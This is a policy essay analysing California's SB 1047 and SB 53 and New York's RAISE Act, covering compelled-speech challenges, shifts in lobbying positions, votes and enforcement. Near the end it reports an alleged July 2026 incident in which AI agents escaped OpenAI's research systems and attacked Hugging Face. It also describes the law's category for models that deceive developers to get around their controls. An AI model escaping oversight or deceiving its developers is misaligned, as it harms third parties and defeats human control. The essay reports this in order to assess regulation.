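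A developer's lawyers would probably base a compelled-speech challenge to SB 53 on the most disputed risk it covers. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user and so contributing to a catastrophe. Some researchers consider this among the greatest dangers of advanced AI, while others think it fanciful. A company that thinks it fanciful would still have to describe how it assesses the risk. It could write that the risk is negligible, but it would be objecting to having to state that view publicly. The argument would be weaker if it were about nerve agents, because almost everyone agrees that helping with a nerve agent would be dangerous.

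The state would also have to show that the risk summaries are commercial speech. Bernal reasoned that information about training data helps customers compare products. But a customer choosing an AI system to draft contracts has little reason to care whether it could help a stranger attack a power grid. Newsom's experts had argued for disclosure mainly because the public and the government needed evidence about risk. That is a strong public interest, but it does not clearly fall under a doctrine about sales.

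Older cases help the state. In 2001 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, upheld a Vermont law that made manufacturers label products containing mercury and tell buyers how to dispose of them safely. Much of the benefit went to people who had never bought the products. A federal challenge to the RAISE Act would probably reach the same court, which does not have to follow *X Corp.*, *NetChoice* or the climate ruling. New York's law could therefore survive an argument that defeated California's.

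The basic report looks safe from a free-speech challenge under current case law, and the framework has a reasonable chance of surviving one. The risk summaries are the most vulnerable part. A court that objected to them could block them and leave the other requirements in force, as the panel in the climate case left SB 253 in force.

It would be worse for California if a court blocked the framework requirement. SB 53 sets no safety standard of its own and regulates a large developer's conduct mainly by requiring it to follow the framework it has published. If California could not make companies publish frameworks, a company could stop publishing one and would then have no framework to follow. Incident reports and whistleblower protections might remain, but the state would lose most of its influence over how developers manage risk before an accident. SB 1047 was less vulnerable in this respect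 because its duty to take reasonable care did not depend on what a company published.

### How the laws compare with the drafting advice

Sokhansanj and Arnold published their advice to legislators in June 2026, after California and New York had finished their laws. They recommend asking companies for facts rather than judgements. They also suggest tying disclosures to a product and how people develop or use it, especially where the information helps customers evaluate the product. Finally, they advise against making businesses adopt the government's framing of a contested issue.

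SB 53 follows the first suggestion only in part. Legislators dropped the requirement that companies publicly explain why they had decided to release a model, which would have been almost pure judgement, but kept the risk summaries. A more cautious law could require companies to list the tests they ran, the scores, and any threshold they had already adopted, and leave the interpretation to readers. Such a law would be easier to defend but less informative, because raw scores mean little to most people and a company could choose tests that its model was sure to pass.

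New York's wording may be slightly safer than California's on this point. A company can describe how it "handles" a risk, as New York requires, by listing what its staff do, whereas California's requirement to describe how it "approaches" a risk sounds more like a request for its philosophy. But New York also requires the description to be "in detail", and under *Central Hudson* a company could argue that the state needs less detail than that, citing California's law as proof. The New York regulator's power to consider more reporting requirements adds to the legal risk, since Judge Forrest has already asked about the limits of a similar power in the xAI appeal.

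Both laws follow the second suggestion fairly well, because they require companies to publish a report for each new model. The frameworks are less closely tied to a particular product, since they describe how a company manages risk across all its frontier models.

The third suggestion is the hardest to follow in a law about catastrophes. Legislators have to say which disasters they mean, or companies will write about whatever suits them. California and New York both adopted a definition of catastrophic risk, which gives companies a state-supplied frame. It is much less partisan than the list of topics in *X Corp.*, and a company may reject the premise in its own words. A court that confined *NIFLA* to heated political disputes would probably accept this frame, but one that followed the glyphosate ruling might not.

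### Federal objections and a new call for court orders

The federal government has also adopted the compelled-speech objection. In his executive order of 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that might violate the First Amendment by making developers disclose information. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

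The administration would find it awkward to press this argument very far. In the same order, Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The First Amendment limits federal agencies as well as states, so a sweeping free-speech ruling against SB 53 could also lead courts to strike down the national standard. Such a ruling could threaten the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act too, a bipartisan House bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission set disclosure rules for training data. Federal lawyers who want a national law to replace the state laws could more safely argue that differing state rules burden interstate commerce.

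The prior-restraint objection may also return. In October 2026, Anthropic urged Newsom to let the state seek court orders against seriously dangerous models, according to *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). In August 2024, Anthropic had worried about SB 1047 because the bill would let the attorney general seek injunctions before any harm had occurred.

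Requiring California to ask a judge before blocking a model's release would protect developers more than a ban enforced by officials, but it would not remove the constitutional problem. The Nixon administration went to court to stop publication of the Pentagon Papers, and the Supreme Court treated the order it wanted as a prior restraint. California would have to argue that releasing a model is not speech, or that the danger is serious and immediate enough to justify blocking the release. The second argument would be far stronger than it was in 2024 if tests showed that a particular model could help someone build a biological weapon. The state might learn of such results from SB 53's risk summaries, among other sources.

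## Which answer changed opponents, votes and outcomes

Few of the bills' early critics have changed their minds as much as Anthropic, which in 2026 asked for the kind of court orders that had worried it in 2024. The critics who softened mostly did so after Wiener removed something they disliked. His letters and famous supporters seem to have persuaded hardly any of them.

### Who moved

After Newsom's veto, the California Chamber of Commerce still described SB 1047 as a bill it opposed (CalChamber, 2024). In August 2024, Calvin had told 80,000 Hours that the trade group TechNet also strongly opposed it. A year later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed both groups as "oppose unless amended" on SB 53.

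AI companies' positions also changed. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, named Meta, Google and OpenAI as opponents of the bill. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, reported that Meta was much friendlier to SB 53.

| Objector | First position | What Wiener offered | Last position |
|---|---|---|---|
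| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed SB 1047 | A disclosure bill, later without audits and with a lower top fine | Oppose SB 53 unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed SB 1047 | The same | Oppose SB 53 unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed SB 1047, later calling it a prior restraint | A bill with no release ban | Opposed SB 53 |
| EFF | Support SB 1047 if amended | Clearer drafting in 2024; no rules on cloud customers in 2025 | Not on the SB 53 lists |
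| Mozilla | Objected to SB 1047 in a joint letter | A narrower shutdown duty and "reasonable care" in 2024; neither duty in 2025 | Not on the SB 53 lists |
| Meta | Opposed SB 1047 | No release ban and few duties for published copies | Called SB 53 "a step in that direction" |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed SB 1047 | A bill aimed at the largest companies | Suggested that some California bills might be unconstitutional |
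| Anthropic | Support SB 1047 if amended | Many of its requests in 2024; disclosure in 2025 | Supported SB 53 |

CalChamber and TechNet took the position "oppose unless amended", and legislators gave them neither the clause they wanted on modified models nor a 60-day period to correct violations. But the two groups also thanked Wiener for "meaningful improvements", and Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported in late August that he was negotiating with opponents in the technology industry. The September cuts followed within days. This is fairly good evidence that concessions softened the two groups' opposition, although not enough to win their support.

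In 2024, Anthropic's position on SB 1047 was "support if amended." Calvin explained that this meant the company was neutral until it got its changes. Alexander wrote that Anthropic eventually came out in support of the bill, but Wiener told Zeff that it never formally did, and the company's cautious letter to Newsom supports Wiener's account.

None of the objectors in the table is known to have changed position because of Wiener's letters. Recruitment added supporters rather than converting opponents. Besides Lessig and Bengio, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and others in entertainment urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), but he vetoed it. Arguing and recruiting did not require giving up any of the bill's safety duties, and they may have helped keep legislators behind the bill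 while Pelosi and other prominent Democrats were urging them to drop it.

### Sincere objections and commercial ones

Calvin doubted that any amendment could satisfy much of the opposition to SB 1047. He told 80,000 Hours that opponents had grown louder as the sponsors amended the bill. In his view, many of them cared less about its details than about what might follow it, and wanted to "slam the door shut on model-level regulation".

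Alexander emphasised money and access. He noted that the investor Ron Conway had given $200,000 to the campaign against recalling Newsom in 2021 and had apparently lobbied against SB 1047. He also quoted a report that Fei-Fei Li had founded a billion-dollar startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz, which the politicians who cited her essay had not mentioned. Some opponents therefore had an interest in the outcome, and Newsom had reason to be grateful to one of them, but this does not show that their arguments were insincere or that Newsom was repaying a favour.

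The best case that opponents were sincere comes from Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, a letter to his readers in the week after the veto of SB 1047, Ng wrote that "open source came closer to taking a major blow than many people realize". He thought legislators should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. He thanked Yann LeCun for defending open research and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, for championing openness. Both had argued for openness in AI before the bill existed. But Ng also thanked several investors, including Marc Andreessen and his colleague Martin Casado, so his list doesn't distinguish principled opposition from business interest either.

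In SB 53, Wiener removed the provisions that people had objected to, and the responses are one way to judge whether the objections were sincere. The bill had no release ban, no shutdown duty and almost no rules about other people's modifications. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Mozilla, which had complained about such rules in 2024, registered no opposition. This suggests their objections were sincere, although they may also have been busy with other things. Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, even though its prior-restraint argument no longer applied. Its speech argument therefore looks more like one of several available reasons to oppose a bill it disliked.

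CalChamber's record doesn't fully fit either story. In its statement on the veto, it offered to work with legislators on "the safety and transparency of frontier AI models", but when they wrote a transparency bill, CalChamber opposed it unless amended. Still, CalChamber had never relied much on the First Amendment and complained openly about cost, confidentiality and penalties, so the charge of using free speech as cover hardly applies to it.

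xAI is the most awkward case for anyone who takes the companies' constitutional arguments at face value. Alexander counts it among SB 1047's supporters, and its founder, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill, including its release ban. Yet xAI later challenged California's training-data law on free-speech grounds, although that law requires much less. The company's view of the First Amendment seems to depend on which secrets it would have to reveal, though it may sincerely think that one law is worth its burdens and the other is not.

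### The votes hardly changed

| | First Senate vote | Assembly vote | Final Senate vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | 32–1 | 49–15 | 29–9 |
| SB 53 | 37–0 | 59–7 | 29–8 |

The first SB 1047 figure comes from California Compute, a website about the bill, and the other two come from Astral Codex Ten. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives the Assembly vote as 41–9. Engadget probably reported an early count, because 41 is the smallest possible majority in the 80-member Assembly and members can add their votes after the roll closes.

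Dropping SB 1047's release ban, shutdown duty and most of its liability provisions won no extra votes on final passage in the California Senate, and only one fewer senator voted against. In the Assembly, ten more members voted in favour and eight fewer voted against. But SB 1047 already had enough votes to pass both houses, and New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a release ban still in it.

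Senate opposition to SB 1047 grew from one vote in May to nine after Wiener narrowed the bill. It may have grown because senators had heard little of the case against the bill when they voted in May. Wiener recalled that almost nobody discussed it in its first three months. This explanation is simpler than treating the votes as support for Calvin's remark about louder opposition. Opposition to SB 53 also grew between its first and last Senate votes, and that bill had become much more demanding in the meantime.

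Public opinion did not settle the bills' fate either, since that depended on two governors. Alexander reports that Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25 in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. Wiener later remembered joint polling as "pushing 80%", which is too high even if undecided respondents are excluded.

### What Newsom wrote in his veto message

Newsom did not mention the First Amendment, free speech, open source or model weights in his veto message. He came closest when he credited California's lead in AI partly to its "free-spirited cultivation of intellectual freedom". He also did not single out the release ban, and described the bill in general terms as requiring developers to adopt "certain safeguards and policies".

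His main complaint was that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this might give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether people used a model in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Large models would face strict rules even for "the most basic functions".

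Free speech seems to have worried Newsom little that month. He didn't mention it in his veto message, where he praised the legislature for sending him bills on misinformation and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio). He had just signed the ban on deceptively altered election material that a federal judge blocked within days, and that ban raised a much plainer free-speech problem than SB 1047 did. Open-source objections are harder to rule out as a reason for the veto. Newsom worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public, and he may have had Li's warnings about open models in mind.

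Alexander did not believe the stated reason. He wrote that opponents had wanted guarantees that the bill would leave small companies alone, and that the constituency for rejecting it because it spared small models was "zero". That is an exaggeration. In September 2025, CalChamber and its partners complained that SB 53 failed to address "small but malicious models" and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047, though they may have made the argument because it was convenient.

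SB 53 gives Alexander's suspicion better support. It also selects models by computing power, and it adds a revenue test. It applies regardless of whether people use a model in hospitals or for trivial tasks, but Newsom signed it. Either the threshold was never his real objection, or he objected to it only when it triggered strict duties. The second reading is plausible, since precise targeting matters less when a rule mostly asks companies to publish documents.

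Wiener recalled in an October 2025 conversation with Frazier and colleagues that Newsom had written in his veto message that the bill had created its own weather system. Newsom actually said this at Dreamforce, a technology conference, in September 2024, before he vetoed the bill.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Wiener has given two compatible explanations for SB 53's success. He told Frazier and colleagues that SB 1047 was a liability law, which "didn't fly", while SB 53 was mainly a transparency law. He told Zeff that large AI companies that did not support SB 53 were at least "not at war with it", and that startups had paid less attention because the bill focused on the largest companies. By his account, the concessions worked mostly by making the opposition less intense.

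Wiener also credits Newsom's working group of experts. He summed up his message to Newsom as "we heard you", meaning that the governor had used his experts to lay out an approach and the legislature had followed it. A governor who vetoed one bill can sign the next without embarrassment if his own advisers recommended much of it. But Newsom signed SB 53 even though it departed from their advice on audits and company size, so the political cover they gave him may have mattered more to him than their exact recommendations.

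There is little evidence that free-speech objections led to the redesign. In October 2025, Rozenshtein asked Wiener whether SB 53 might compel speech. Wiener said that courts had gone too far in protecting corporate speech, and recalled his San Francisco law requiring health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks, which the city had to repeal because it was losing in court. He saw safety disclosures as no different from the reports that companies file for investors. He had clearly thought about the problem, but did not say it had shaped the bill. By contrast, he said that his 2024 amendments on open source and the shutdown duty had responded to feedback, particularly from open-source developers.

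In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic contrasted the bill with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before and said that it and other leading developers already followed similar practices. This made it harder to claim that compliance was impossible. But one company's view was clearly not decisive in either year. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 although Anthropic had told him that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, and he signed SB 53 in 2025 although OpenAI had written to him arguing that AI companies should have to follow only federal standards.

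The Trump administration had also turned away from AI safety, and Vice President JD Vance told a conference in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" instead. This encouraged opponents of regulation but made it harder for Newsom, a Democrat, to leave the matter to Washington. He had written in his veto message that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. By September 2025, Congress had still not passed a comparable law, and the US Senate had voted 99–1 against stopping states from writing their own.

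New York is weak evidence that a governor can accept a disclosure law without a working group. Hochul had no expert group of her own and still signed one after insisting on a rewrite. However, the text she adopted came largely from California, where the working group had already done its work.

### What the sponsors paid

Supporters of SB 53 gave up the duty to take reasonable care, the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the audits and the checks on cloud customers. Supporters of the RAISE Act gave up a release ban and accepted a 90% cut in the maximum fine. Someone could understandably call the RAISE Act gutted, because without the ban, a developer that discovers its model could help kill a hundred people may still release it in New York if it files its statement and publishes the required summaries.

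Winshell (2025) presented the critics' case in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reporting that technology industry lobbying had weakened SB 53. Late changes also narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections. The September text mainly protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers such a risk may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which has the gap that SB 53's sponsors had set out to close. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reported that, in November, Wiener could not recall key details of those changes.

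Wiener agreed with Rozenshtein that a company could comply with the disclosure duty by saying it had no safety policy, and was counting on embarrassment to prevent this. The text requires large developers to write, implement and follow a framework, so refusing to write one would be risky. But committee staff described the duty as explaining "whether and how" a company manages catastrophic risks, so a developer could probably say that it does very little about some of them.

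Supporters can reply that most of what they gave up in California had never become law. Newsom had already vetoed the stronger bill, SB 1047, and might have vetoed another like it. SB 53 roughly followed Dean Ball's suggestion to split SB 1047 into smaller pieces. The choice in New York was less clear, because legislators had passed the release ban and Hochul might not have carried out her threat to veto the bill.

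The law's approach has also spread to other states. By October 2026, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) was comparing three state laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, the third in Illinois. In February, Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) had reported that Wiener thought SB 53 would make a good national standard. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, called SB 53 a "critical first step" that would produce evidence for later policy. They are well informed but have a stake in the debate. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's working group and has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser to the report, has joined OpenAI.

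Some of SB 53's sponsors now back a follow-up bill, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026 with Encode and the Secure AI Project as co-sponsors. Its name, *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, 2026), points to common standards and outside review, which SB 53 lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, welcomed the bill for bringing SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

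### What the laws have produced so far

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the first official summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due a year later. They will be anonymous and aggregated, so readers won't learn which company had which accident. In 2025, Wiener predicted "pretty good compliance" but expected disputes over how much companies would redact as trade secrets. It is too early to say whether he was right.

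The hardest test so far came in July 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to act on their own) reached the public internet from OpenAI's research systems and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed signs of their escape and learned of the attack only from Hugging Face.

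It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this. Under the law, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A second category covers catastrophic harm. A third covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing its models at the time, so lawyers could dispute whether the third category applied.

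Since the Hugging Face attack, limiting some of these categories to actual harm looks like one of the more damaging concessions to business, though it looked minor in September 2025. An escape that injures nobody is the kind of warning a reporting system should collect. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Attorney General Rob Bonta also sought information by subpoena. In September, the California Department of Justice announced a subpoena for documents and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported Bonta's complaint that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information,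 blog posts and heavily edited messages. Bonta sued OpenAI in November under California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. An unfair-competition claim can rest on a breach of another statute, so his choice does not prove that SB 53 was useless to him, but he clearly did not think disclosure had told him enough.

New York's law is not yet in force, so it has no track record yet. The state opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a team to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

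Officials in both states are already considering duties that the sponsors gave up. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported in September that Hochul thought New York could require a "kill switch". In November, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The modest laws may have prepared the way for tougher ones, but it is equally arguable that the summer's attacks would have pushed both governors in this direction anyway.

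### Evidence that would settle the argument

Between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and his signing of SB 53, Wiener dropped the liability provisions and the release ban, the working group published its report, Anthropic gave its full support, and a new administration took office in Washington. Any of these changes could explain why Newsom signed. Comparing California with New York doesn't show which one mattered, because Hochul copied SB 53. Illinois isn't an independent comparison either, since Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 also inspired its law.

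Private records would help more than another public statement. The advice Newsom's staff gave him before each decision could show whether anyone raised free speech, open models or his donors. Comparing dated drafts of SB 53 with the messages legislators received could show who asked for which cut. The San Francisco Public Press requested such records and got an archive of letters. The Senate Rules Committee withheld direct communications with Wiener and his staff under an exemption that allowed it to withhold them but did not require it to.

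New bills could also help show which explanation is right. If a governor signed a release ban that developers strongly supported, that would suggest company opposition had mattered more than the ban itself. If a governor vetoed a bill that only required disclosure and that no expert group had prepared, the working group would look more important than it does now. Part of this test may come soon, because California will have a new governor in January 2027 and the ASSURE Act is already before the legislature.
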